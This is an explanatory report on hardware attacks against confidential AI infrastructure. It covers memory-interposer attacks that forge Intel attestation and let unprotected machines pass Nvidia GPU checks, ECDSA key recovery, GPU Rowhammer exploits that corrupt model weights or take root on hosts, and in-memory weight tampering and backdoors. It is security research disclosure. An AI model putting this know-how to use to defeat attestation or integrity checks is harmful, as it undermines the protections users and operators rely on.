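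Apple promised to answer some of this in an update to its security guide later in 2026. The monitoring service ConductAtlas recorded a copy of the guide's contents, which has chapters on hardware integrity and anticipated attacks but none on Google's cloud. Apple has also promised researchers access to live servers in a research mode, which would let them test the software on the real hardware over a network. They would still need someone in Google's data center to open a server's case.

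## Memory interposers: breaking attestation for cloud processors and Nvidia GPUs

On the servers Apple uses in Google's cloud, Intel's TDX protects the processor and Nvidia's confidential computing protects the GPU. Many other AI services combine a processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) with an Nvidia GPU in the same way. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to forge the processor's attestation. An attacker can then pass off unprotected GPU work as confidential without breaking the GPU's own protections.

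### How the processor and the GPU share data

Nvidia's confidential computing requires a server processor with its own TEE as well as a GPU. A program on that processor gives the GPU its work and handles the prompts and weights before the GPU does, so the program runs in a confidential virtual machine protected by the TEE. According to Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the processor must be an Intel model with TDX or an AMD model with SEV.

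The H100, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, was the first GPU to support all this. In confidential mode it reserves most of its memory as a protected region that the host cannot read, and hides most of its control registers. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) tried to read about 4.2 million register positions from the host. In ordinary mode 7.94 percent returned a value, compared with 0.02 percent (1,042 positions) in confidential mode. Nvidia has not documented what most of those 1,042 positions are for.

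The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's memory either, so the two exchange data through a "bounce buffer", a piece of ordinary memory that both can access:

1. The virtual machine encrypts the data with a key it shares with the GPU.
2. It puts the ciphertext in the bounce buffer.
3. The GPU copies the ciphertext over the PCIe connection, checks it for tampering and decrypts it into its protected memory.

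Results return the same way. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret at startup and derive 44 keys from it, with separate ones for different parts of the GPU and for each direction. The encryption also uses a 96-bit number that changes with every message. If a user sends the same prompt twice, an eavesdropper on the link records two unrelated ciphertexts. Resending an old message doesn't help an attacker, because the receiver now expects a different number. This protects against PCIe-link attacks such as Hermes.

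Gu and colleagues still found some leaks, though none exposes prompts or weights. Nvidia's software encrypts the commands to the GPU but leaves their headers readable, so an attacker who controls the host can follow when commands start and finish, and could perhaps repeat or drop some. The attacker can also estimate a transfer's size roughly from how long it takes. The researchers reported these problems to Nvidia.

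### Two attestations

A customer needs evidence about both the processor and the GPU. The processor signs a report that identifies the software in the virtual machine, and the GPU signs one that identifies its own firmware and settings.

Nvidia burns a unique key into each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. The GPU uses this key to certify a second key, which signs its attestation reports. A report has room for 64 measurements, which are digests of firmware and settings. Software in the virtual machine compares them with a list of correct values from Nvidia and checks with an Nvidia server whether any of the certificates have been revoked. The virtual machine should send work to the GPU only if both checks pass.

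The customer's trust in the GPU therefore depends on the virtual machine, which checks the GPU and holds the keys for the link. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

Speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid the system. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with and without protection on a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Protection slowed well-configured inference by about 1 to 3 percent, although standard software could lose 30 to 40 percent of its speed until they adjusted it. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10 to 13 percent. They measured only performance and did not test whether the protection works.

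### Whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over a fast connection called NVLink. On Hopper systems this traffic is unencrypted. Nvidia added NVLink encryption in the next generation, Blackwell, and kept it in the latest, Rubin.

| Generation | Link to the processor | Links between GPUs | The GPU's high-bandwidth memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Unencrypted |
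| Blackwell (B200) | Encrypted | Encrypted | Probably unencrypted, but sources disagree |
| Rubin | Encrypted | Encrypted | Not in Nvidia's list of encrypted connections |

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that Blackwell GPUs encrypt their high-bandwidth memory, but it was written before any cloud company offered these GPUs in confidential mode. Tinfoil (2026), a confidential AI provider, writes that this memory is unencrypted and that encryption covers only the processor's memory, the PCIe link and NVLink. Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown to communication and found almost no effect on computation inside the GPU, which fits Tinfoil's account better. However, their introduction also describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory.

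Nvidia's description of its Vera Rubin platform lists encryption for the PCIe, NVLink and processor-to-GPU connections. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* adds that the platform "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could mean encrypting them or only blocking access to them.

The difference matters less than it might seem, because high-bandwidth memory leaves no room for an interposer, and opening the GPU's package to probe it would probably destroy the chip. According to Nvidia's release notes, the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with memory chips outside the GPU's package, does encrypt the traffic to them.

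The server's removable memory modules are a much easier target.

### How repeated ciphertext becomes a dictionary

Intel and AMD encrypt main memory differently from how Nvidia encrypts its link. As *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains, the processor combines each value with its address before encrypting it, so the same value gives different ciphertexts at different addresses. But no counter changes from one write to the next, so writing the same value to the same address twice gives the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

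Suppose a program processes a secret number one digit at a time and keeps the current digit, which can be 0, 1 or 2, at a fixed address. During setup, the program writes each possible digit to that address in a known order, and an attacker records the ciphertexts.

| Digit | Ciphertext at this address |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7C |
| 1 | E2 |
| 2 | B5 |

The program then starts processing the secret, and the attacker records B5, 7C and E2. The dictionary maps these values to the digits 2, 0 and 1, which in base 3 represent 2 × 9 + 0 × 3 + 1 = 19.

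The attacker has learned the secret without the encryption key. But the dictionary works only at one address and only for values whose ciphertext the attacker has already identified.

Software that makes digital signatures can give an attacker this opportunity. It prepares a table of possible values, then processes a long secret number in short pieces, looking up one table entry for each. With 4-bit pieces, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit secret takes 64 look-ups. The attacker needs a dictionary of 16 ciphertexts, whereas guessing the whole number could take up to 2^256 tries.

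Programmers usually write such software so that its running time doesn't depend on the secret. This stops timing attacks, but an attacker can still use a dictionary because the values still pass through memory.

Intel could have avoided the problem by storing a counter with every block of memory, as it did in an earlier version of SGX for personal computers. But that version protected at most 512 MB, and Intel wanted to protect up to 1 TB on servers. If every 64-byte block needed 16 more bytes for a counter and a checksum, 1 TB of data would need another 256 GB, and the processor would have to read and update those records constantly. Intel therefore gave up the counters and the replay protection they provided.

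### From one secret number to the signing key

ECDSA, a widely used signature method, needs a new random number for every signature. This number is called a nonce, written k. To sign a message, the software computes

s = (h + r·d) / k mod n

where d is the private key, h is a digest of the message, r is a number calculated from k, and n is a fixed public number. "Mod n" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. Everyone can see h, r, s and n, so the equation has two unknowns, d and k, and nobody can solve it for either.

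Once an attacker learns k, only d is unknown. Multiplying both sides by k gives s·k = h + r·d. Subtracting h and dividing by r then gives the private key:

d = (s·k − h) / r mod n

Suppose n is 23, the digest h is 5, and the signature is r = 7 and s = 6. The attacker has used the dictionary to find that k is 19. Then s·k − h is 6 × 19 − 5 = 109, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23. Dividing by 7 here means finding the number that, multiplied by 7, also leaves 17. That number is 9, the private key, because 7 × 9 = 63 = 2 × 23 + 17.

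Real keys have 256 bits or more, but the calculation is the same, requires only one signature, and takes a computer a fraction of a second.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

An attacker can see the ciphertext by putting a memory interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its socket. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes an earlier attack on SGX that learns secrets from the memory addresses a program uses, which processors do not encrypt. The TEE.fail team cites an estimate of around $170,000 for that setup. In 2025, two teams built three much cheaper setups.

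| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | KU Leuven and University of Birmingham | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, its newer successor |
| Cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the interposer does | Redirects memory accesses | Reads the traffic | Reads the traffic |
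| Systems broken | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Main result | Access to SGX memory, defeat of SEV attestation | An SGX attestation key | Intel's attestation for SGX and TDX, signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

Battering RAM continues the Leuven team's work on BadRAM, a 2024 attack that Intel and AMD answered with software fixes, according to KU Leuven. The new interposer behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then silently redirects accesses for protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025).

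This lets the attacker replay old data. Suppose a protected program stores a setting that allows outside access and later changes it to forbid access. The attacker keeps the old ciphertext and returns it when the processor next reads that address. The key and address have not changed, so the old ciphertext decrypts correctly, and without a counter the processor cannot detect that the data is out of date. The team could also read SGX-protected memory directly.

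WireTap's interposer only observes memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers used a dictionary of ciphertexts to extract an attestation key from an Intel server. The researchers, quoted by The Hacker News, say WireTap mainly breaks the secrecy of data, while Battering RAM mainly breaks its integrity.

Intel said both attacks were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. TDX arrived with newer servers, which use DDR5 memory that is faster and harder to observe. The TEE.fail team therefore had to show that an interposer also works on DDR5.

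*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) describes a memory interposer attack on a fifth-generation Xeon. Intel requires at least eight memory modules to run TDX or SGX, and these provide 16 channels, but the interposer observes only one. The researchers therefore modified the server's operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also had to make the processor write the data to memory instead of keeping it in its cache, and to pause the protected program at the right moments.

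An attacker therefore needs both physical access and full control of the operating system, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) also points out. A cloud operator already controls the operating system.

The attack targeted a small Intel program that holds each processor's certification key. This key certifies the keys that sign attestation reports for both SGX and TDX. According to CyberInsider, the team recovered ECDSA nonces and calculated the certification key from them. The server was fully up to date and had Intel's highest trust status, so a customer who rejected outdated machines would still have accepted its signature.

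Chuang and colleagues also tested an AMD Zen 5 server processor with "ciphertext hiding", which prevents the host's software from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. This feature doesn't help against an interposer, which reads the ciphertext directly from the bus. They extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, inside a protected virtual machine. They did not report extracting AMD's attestation key, and their attack on GPU attestation relied on an Intel key.

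### Passing attestation without protection

With the certification key, an attacker can approve an attestation key of their own and use it to sign any report. Chuang and colleagues applied this to dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network for running ordinary programs under TDX with little change to their code. In principle, the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker extracts the certification key from one genuine Intel processor.
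2. They use it to sign a false report that approved software is running in a TDX virtual machine.
3. They obtain a genuine report from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer.
4. The customer's software finds valid signatures on both reports and sends its data.
5. The work runs on a machine with no protection, and the machine's owner can read everything.

The team ran two applications outside any TEE, one that hosts programming notebooks and one that provides a chat interface to a language model. Both still passed Nvidia's attestation.

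The GPU in the other computer worked as intended. Its key stayed secret, and its attestation report was accurate. The customer wrongly concluded that this GPU was running the workload, because the only evidence for that came from the processor's forged attestation.

A toolkit could close part of this gap by tying each GPU report to a particular processor and session, so that nobody could reuse it with another. That alone would probably not protect the customer, because in the procedure that Gu and colleagues describe, the virtual machine checks the GPU, but the GPU does not check the virtual machine. An attacker could connect a genuine GPU in confidential mode to a fake virtual machine, which would then hold the keys for the encrypted link. The GPU would encrypt its results correctly and send them to the attacker.

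The attack is also easier to scale than most physical attacks. An attacker can extract a certification key from a server they bought themselves and keep at home, then use it to impersonate a protected machine to strangers without ever touching a customer's server. Probing an Edge TPU, by comparison, reveals information only about the model on that device.

The damage from one broken machine depends on how the service distributes its secrets. Secret Network, a blockchain system for private contracts, gives all its participating machines the same master key. Chuang and colleagues used their interposer to extract a private key from one machine's SGX memory, then used it to obtain the master key, which gave access to the whole network's private data. They did not need the stolen certification key for this. An AI company that gave every server the same key to its encrypted weights would run a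 similar risk.

### Whether physical attacks should count

AMD and Intel do not dispute that the attacks work. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it "does not plan to provide mitigations" because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025) and confirms that the research applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and to the Xeon 6. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update.

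The companies had published years earlier that their protections did not cover physical attacks. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic measuring equipment, notes that the threat models for confidential computing "have always excluded physical attacks". Cloud companies have guards, locked rooms and cameras, and a chip maker can reasonably rely on them.

Chuang and colleagues answer that many customers use TEEs so that they do not have to trust whoever runs the machine. This is clearest in networks such as Phala's and Secret's, which let people join with their own hardware if it passes attestation, so the person responsible for physical security is also the possible attacker. The Battering RAM team adds that brief physical access to the server is enough, and suggests rogue cloud employees, technicians and law enforcement as possible attackers, according to SecurityWeek. Someone could also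 tamper with memory modules in the factory or during shipping.

Other descriptions of the technology define its threat model differently. Gu and colleagues include attackers with physical access who may read the host's memory, and exclude only sophisticated attacks such as opening a chip's package. Tinfoil describes confidential computing as assuming that an attacker can read and change any data outside the chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur go further and list protection against interposers on PCIe and DDR memory among Nvidia's goals, while excluding "sophisticated physical attacks".

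Nvidia can meet that goal for PCIe, where it controls the encryption. For DDR memory, it depends on Intel and AMD, which exclude interposer attacks from their threat models. A customer who has read only Nvidia's white paper could easily and mistakenly believe that someone has taken responsibility for defending against this attack.

The chip vendors have kept their documented promises, so the researchers' case is stronger against the companies that build services on these chips. A service that tells users not even its cloud provider can read their data needs protection from the provider's physical access. The low price of these attacks also weakens the vendors' practical reason for excluding physical attacks. A vendor can plausibly disregard a $170,000 attack as one that only governments and a few laboratories would carry out, but a single dissatisfied employee could afford one that costs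 $1,000 or less.

### What has changed since

The main response so far has been to check a machine's location. Chuang and colleagues report that after their disclosure, several projects began using methods that let a user confirm that a server is in a secure data center. Some are also introducing lists of approved processors, so that a machine whose processor is not listed receives no secrets even if its attestation is valid.

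A list of approved processors stops someone who extracts a key from a server at home, because that server's processor is not on the list, but it does not stop an employee who extracts a key from an approved processor in the data center. Location checks have a similar limit. They also require users to place some trust in the cloud company again, because its guards have to keep interposers out. Apple's ledger of hardware in Google's cloud works much like a list of approved processors.

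Nvidia now depends less on Intel and AMD for confidential computing because its Vera processor supports it, unlike Vera's predecessor, Grace. The Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 36 Vera processors and 72 Rubin GPUs in one protected system, and Nvidia says it is in full production. A customer can check the whole rack's processors, GPUs, network hardware and software together, which should make it harder for an attacker to use an attestation report from a GPU elsewhere.

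This does not settle whether an interposer would work on Vera. Vera's memory comes in replaceable modules, though of a different type from those in the three attacks. The answer depends largely on whether Vera's memory encryption is deterministic. In its description of the platform, Nvidia emphasizes the encryption of connections between chips.

Another upcoming improvement is encryption built into the PCIe connection, which makes the bounce buffer unnecessary. Linux added initial support for it in February 2026. It should speed up transfers and reduce the chance of software mistakes, but it does not protect the memory modules.

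### Which AI services depend on these processors

*Confidential LLM Inference* reports that Azure and Google Cloud were offering H100s in confidential mode by 2025. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists 11 cloud companies adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, including Azure, CoreWeave, IBM Cloud, Lambda and Nebius. The article does not specify their processors, but any of them that offers a confidential Hopper or Blackwell system depends on an Intel or AMD processor, because Nvidia requires one.

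| Service | Protection for the processor | How a memory interposer would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential Hopper and Blackwell systems in public clouds | Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | Could undermine protection of the whole job, including the GPU's part |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute in Google's cloud | Intel TDX and an independent root of trust | Attacker would also need to defeat the second root |
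| Google's Private AI Compute | AMD SEV-SNP on the servers around the TPUs | Could expose requests on those servers |
| Apple's own servers | Apple's chip | No memory socket for an interposer |
| Vera Rubin systems | Nvidia's Vera | None of the three teams tested it |

The exposed processors include recent ones. Asad and Grunseid's test server combined B200 GPUs with a Xeon 6, one of the families on Intel's list.

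### What an attacker in the data center would still have to do

To get users' prompts, a technician must first install an interposer in a server, which requires shutting the server down, taking it out of its rack and opening it. The shutdown erases the data in memory and will appear in the operator's records, so the best opportunity is probably a scheduled repair. The interposer can stay in place afterward because attestation covers firmware and software and does not detect an extra circuit beside a memory module.

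For an attack like TEE.fail, the technician also needs control of the host's operating system. Large cloud companies usually give server repair staff and software administrators different permissions, so a technician would have to find an accomplice or break into the system separately. Services that remove administrator access, as Google and Apple say theirs do, make this even harder.

The attacker still can't simply read prompts and weights as they pass. The interposer covers one of 16 channels, and a dictionary works only for values the attacker has already identified. The encryption processes data in 16-byte blocks, each large enough for sixteen 8-bit weights. Those weights have 2^128 possible combinations, far too many for a dictionary, and the attacker has no known examples to start from. Ordinary text varies less, but most blocks of it still wouldn't be in the dictionary. A signing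 key is a much better target because the software repeatedly handles a small set of predictable values.

The key also stays the same after a restart, so an attacker can extract it from an idle server with no customer data on it and use it later to make a forged machine.

The attacker then has to get some customers' requests sent to that machine. In a public cloud, the operator's software decides which server a customer gets, and a technician can't normally change that. In Apple's service, the phone also checks Apple's approvals and encrypts its request only for particular servers. An attacker with a stolen Intel key but no influence over the network could make a machine appear genuine, but no customers would use it.

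Most of these obstacles disappear if the attacker is the cloud company, or a government that can compel it to cooperate. The company can schedule the repair, change the operating system, choose the server and direct the requests to that server. The memory encryption on current Intel and AMD servers would not stop the attack. The company would still risk discovery by its staff and outside auditors.

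## Nvidia GPUs: memory bit flips and a voltage glitch

On some Nvidia cards, an ordinary program can change bits in memory that belongs to someone else, and in several experiments such a program took over the whole computer. Unlike installing a memory interposer, this attack doesn't require opening the server, so it may be available to customers who rent time on a shared GPU. A card's owner can cause a different kind of fault by disturbing the chip's supply voltage on a workbench. In November 2026, one owner reported using this method to turn a mining card into the equivalent of an A100, a data-center GPU.

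### How repeated access flips a bit

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. To read data, the chip has to activate the whole row that contains it, which slightly disturbs the rows on either side. If a program activates a row thousands of times between two refreshes, a bit in a neighboring row can flip from 1 to 0 or 0 to 1.

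This is called Rowhammer. The attacker's program never accesses the cell that flips, so the usual rules about which program may write to which memory don't prevent it. Researchers have studied the problem since 2014 in the main memory of computers and phones. Many memory chips now have a defense called Target Row Refresh, which looks for rows with unusually many activations and refreshes their neighbors early. Attackers can get around it by activating decoy rows as well.

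Graphics cards use a type of memory called GDDR, which seemed harder to attack because it refreshes faster than ordinary memory and a GPU takes up to four times as long to access its memory as a CPU does. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits in GDDR. Nvidia does not reveal which addresses lie near each other in the memory chips, so the University of Toronto researchers worked this out from small differences in access time. They made up for the slow access by running many threads at once.

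### From 0.5 to 32,768

A 16-bit floating-point number consists of one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. For most numbers, the value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1,024)

A weight of 0.5 is 2^(−1), so its exponent bits hold the number 14, or 01110 in binary, and its fraction is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30. The weight is now 2^(30 − 15) = 2^15 = 32,768.

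| Bit flipped in a weight of 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | **32,768** |
| Second exponent bit | 0.00195 |
| Last exponent bit | 1 |
| First fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | 0.5005 |

Most flips do little harm, but flips of the top exponent bit are an exception. That bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, a range that includes nearly all the weights of a typical network. Changing it to 1 usually makes the weight 65,536 times larger.

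Suppose a neuron has the weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3. For one picture it receives the inputs 1, 2 and 1, and its sum is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.4. For another it receives 1, 1 and 2, and its sum is 0.9. If a bit flip changes the first weight from 0.5 to 32,768, the sums become 32,767.9 and 32,768.4, which both round to 32,768 in 16-bit floating point. The neuron no longer distinguishes the two pictures, and its output is so large that it outweighs the other neurons' outputs in the next layer's sums.

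Lin and colleagues tested this on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. They attacked four of the memory's banks, which are sections with their own rows, and flipped eight bits. A single flip could reduce the accuracy of each of five image classifiers to below 1 percent. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 0.1 percent, the same as guessing at random among the classifiers' 1,000 categories. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* compares this to "catastrophic brain damage".

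The attacker needs a flip to hit the top exponent bit of a weight. If each of the eight flips is equally likely to land on any of a weight's 16 bits, the chance that at least one hits that bit is 1 − (15/16)^8, or about 40 percent. The chance is lower if some cells change only from 1 to 0. The attacker must also get the GPU to store the victim's weights in the vulnerable memory, by reserving and releasing memory in a suitable order. The attack assumes that attacker and victim take turns on the same GPU, so a customer who rents a whole card is not exposed to other customers in this way.

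The researchers saw no bit flips on an RTX 3080 gaming card or on an A100, which uses high-bandwidth memory. They tested few cards because the memory is soldered in place, so they had to buy another GPU for each new sample.

The researchers informed Nvidia and the large cloud companies in January 2025. Nvidia confirmed the problem and recommended turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data so that the card can correct a flipped bit. On the A6000, ECC slows inference by up to 10 percent and takes up 6.25 percent of the memory, or 3 GB.

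### Taking over the host computer

In April 2026, three teams announced attacks that went beyond damaging a model. All three targeted the GPU's page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical memory locations. For example, an entry might send the attacker's program to page 5 (0101 in binary), while page 13 (1101) contains a page table. If the first bit of the entry flips, it points to page 13 instead, and the program can write to that page table. The program can then change other entries without any more flips and give itself access to the rest of the GPU's memory.

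Page-table entries can also point to the host computer's memory. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes how two independent teams used this to reach the host from Ampere-generation Nvidia cards. One team's attack, GDDRHammer, changes the last level of the page tables, and the other's, GeForge, changes the level above it. The GeForge team found 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a gaming card, and 202 on an RTX A6000. On the computer with the RTX 3060, the team obtained a root shell, which runs commands with the highest privileges.

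Both attacks work only if the IOMMU, which limits the host memory a device can access, is off. According to Schneier, that is the default in BIOS settings. An administrator can block both attacks by turning the IOMMU on.

GPUBreach, the third attack, works even with the IOMMU on, because the GPU still needs access to some buffers that it shares with Nvidia's driver. By changing data in those buffers, the researchers triggered memory errors in the driver, which let them write to the kernel and open a root shell. Like Samsung's neural-processor driver, Nvidia's driver trusted data that an attacker could alter. According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, the researchers also read secret keys that a program was using on the GPU, and reduced a language model's accuracy from 80 percent to zero.

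The GPUBreach team points out that GDDRHammer did not produce a root shell. Andrew Kwong, one of GDDRHammer's developers, says it can read and write all of the host's memory. If he is right, the lack of a root shell matters little, because an attacker with that much access has effectively taken over the computer.

Nvidia said in response to GPUBreach that it might update its Rowhammer advisory. Google offered the researchers a $600 reward, while serious flaws in its Chrome browser can earn $43,000. Heise online infers that Google does not consider the danger very great. Google may have reasoned that few of its cloud customers share this kind of card with strangers.

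### GPUThor and the limits of error correction

Nvidia's advice to turn on ECC was reasonable in 2025, since all the flips Lin and colleagues had found affected single bits. The type of ECC on these cards corrects one wrong bit in a block of data and detects two, but it can introduce another error if three are wrong.

A simpler code shows why. Suppose the memory stores every 0 as 0000 and every 1 as 1111.

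- If one bit of 0000 flips, the result is 0001. The nearest valid pattern is 0000, so the card restores it.
- If two bits flip, the result is 0011, which is equally far from both patterns. The card detects an error but can't repair it.
- If three bits flip, the result is 0111. The nearest valid pattern is now 1111, so the card "corrects" the data to the wrong value and reports no problem.

Real ECC uses far fewer extra bits but fails in the same way.

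In August 2026, the Toronto researchers disclosed GPUThor, which causes enough bit flips for two or three to fall in the same block. Earlier GPU attacks activated the target's neighbor and the decoy rows about equally often. GPUThor activates the neighbor far more often and uses the decoys only to keep Target Row Refresh occupied.

The GPUThor team attacked four memory banks on each of four workstation cards, for 24 hours per bank. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off, with the most on the RTX A5000. Two earlier attacks, GPUHammer and GDDRHammer, produced 16 and 758 flips per gigabyte, respectively.

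Multiple flips in one block were still rare. Across all four cards, the researchers found 387 blocks of 16 bytes with two flips and only two blocks with three. When they turned ECC on and attacked one bank of an RTX A6000 for a day, they got 11 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one silent error.

Each detected error stops every program on the card, which then needs a reset. With ECC on, GPUThor caused a crash about every two hours, so it is a practical way to keep a shared GPU out of service, but much less practical for altering a model unnoticed. If the ratio in this test is typical, an attacker would crash the card about 11 times for each silent error, and that error would still have to land somewhere useful to the attacker. An operator who watches the card's error counters would probably notice.

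GPUThor also gave the researchers root access to the host, using the attack code from GPUBreach. The Korean article *엔비디아 워크스테이션 GPU, ECC 뚫려 루트 권한까지…GPUThor 공격 공개* (송, 2026) puts the time needed at 1.1 minutes, down from 21.9 hours. The team almost certainly measured this with ECC off, because one silent error a day would not allow such a fast attack. The published error rates suggest that ECC still slows attackers down considerably, although both articles' headlines mention its defeat together with root access, which could imply that it no longer offers any protection against a takeover.

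| Attack | Cards | Conditions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | ECC off, shared GPU | Image classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 0.1% |
| GDDRHammer (April 2026) | RTX A6000 | IOMMU off | Access to all of the host's memory |
| GeForge (April 2026) | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | IOMMU off | Root shell on the RTX 3060's host |
| GPUBreach (April 2026) | RTX A6000 | Works with IOMMU on | Root shell, theft of keys |
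| GPUThor (August 2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Flips on all four with ECC off; errors on the A6000 with ECC on | Crashes and one silent error despite ECC; fast root access |

An attacker needs permission to run a program on the GPU, but no special privileges or physical access. Even a machine with only one customer is therefore at risk if it runs untrusted code, such as a downloaded program. GPUThor advises operators not to let different customers share a GPU and to restrict untrusted programs. Nvidia's July 2025 notice stated that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". This was true of the bit flips in GPUHammer, but GPUThor shows that the claim is too strong.

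### The study behind CNN's chatbot report

On October 29, 2026, CNN's *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported on research by Eclypsium, which sells tools for checking firmware and hardware. The research did not involve Rowhammer or any other hardware fault. According to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), Nvidia was its partner in the demonstration.

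The attack changes a model's weights after the server has loaded them into memory, so checking the model file's digest or signature beforehand does not detect the change. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium, which calls this an "integrity gap" between the model that was loaded and the one producing answers.

According to Kalaycı's *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (2026), an attacker must first control either the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators operate a server remotely, or the data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, to exploit the gap. Certain protections must also be off. The attacker can then use the DPU to read and change code and data in the server's memory.

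In one example from Eclypsium, changed weights made a model give a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, a model advised a patient with chest pain to stay home instead of seeking immediate care. The attack takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing, according to a Taiwanese report, 何 (2026), *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*.

These changes are much more precise than the damage in GPUHammer. An attacker who can write to memory directly can choose which weights to change and by how much, and leave the rest of the model working normally. With Rowhammer, the attacker depends on which cells happen to flip. Even so, *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Rowhammer planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the attacker supplies a certain trigger.

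Getting control of the DPU is the hard part, though Eclypsium has separately shown that it can be done. In the talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov presented a way to bypass secure boot on Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU and then access the host's memory from it. But an attacker who already controls such a component could harm the server in many other ways. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes the host's own operating system and drivers as the easiest target.

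Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. Eclypsium responded that the protections depend on how an operator configures them, and that other manufacturers' hardware has the same weakness. Two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. Eclypsium also briefed the US National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

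The experiment is good evidence that checking a model file is not enough, but weaker evidence that an outsider could carry out the attack on a well-run chatbot service, because the demonstration started from a compromised server. Confidential computing should make the attack harder, since it should prevent the DPU and the management controller from writing to a protected virtual machine or the GPU's protected memory.

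### An A100 inside a mining card

Nvidia sold the CMP 170HX for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It uses the same GA100 chip as the A100, but with most of the chip's features disabled. Ethereum stopped using miners in 2022, so these cards lost their original purpose.

Nvidia has used the GA100 in almost 20 products. Making one design and disabling different parts of it is cheaper than designing 20 chips, and it lets a manufacturer sell chips with defects. The GA100 has 128 processing units, but Nvidia enables only 108 on every A100, so a chip with a few bad units can still be sold as one. Nvidia restricts the mining card much further. One version offers 8 GB of memory, although about 80 GB is present.

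*Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) describes how to remove these restrictions. Earlier software tools had raised the usable memory of the 8 GB version to 64 GB. Kate's voltage glitch raised it to as much as 80 GB, depending on the card, and unlocked more of the chip's other features.

In one benchmark of 16-bit arithmetic, an unlocked card reached 85.9 trillion operations per second, 18 percent more than an ordinary A100's 72.5 trillion. Most of the difference came from the unlocked card having 124 working units instead of 108. Kate also connected two unlocked cards over NVLink.

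Amir (2026) cautions in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* that the evidence for the card's lead over the A100 comes from this single benchmark. The same test recorded only about 13 GB per second over PCIe, which is PCIe 3.0 speed, although Kate lists the faster PCIe 4.0 among the features the glitch can unlock.

### Why a blown fuse should only restrict

A chip's fuses are tiny links that a strong current changes permanently. The chip reads an intact fuse as 0 and a blown one as 1. Manufacturers use fuses to record settings that should survive every restart, such as which parts of the chip are switched off.

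Nobody can repair a blown fuse at a reasonable cost, so the settings can change in only one direction. A careful designer uses this to ensure that tampering brings no benefit. Suppose three fuses each control one block of memory, and blowing a fuse switches its block off. A card with the pattern 0 1 1, where 1 means blown, can use only the first block. If its owner finds a way to blow fuses, the only other possible pattern is 1 1 1, which leaves the card with no memory. The owner can't get back to 0 0 0, which would switch on all three blocks.

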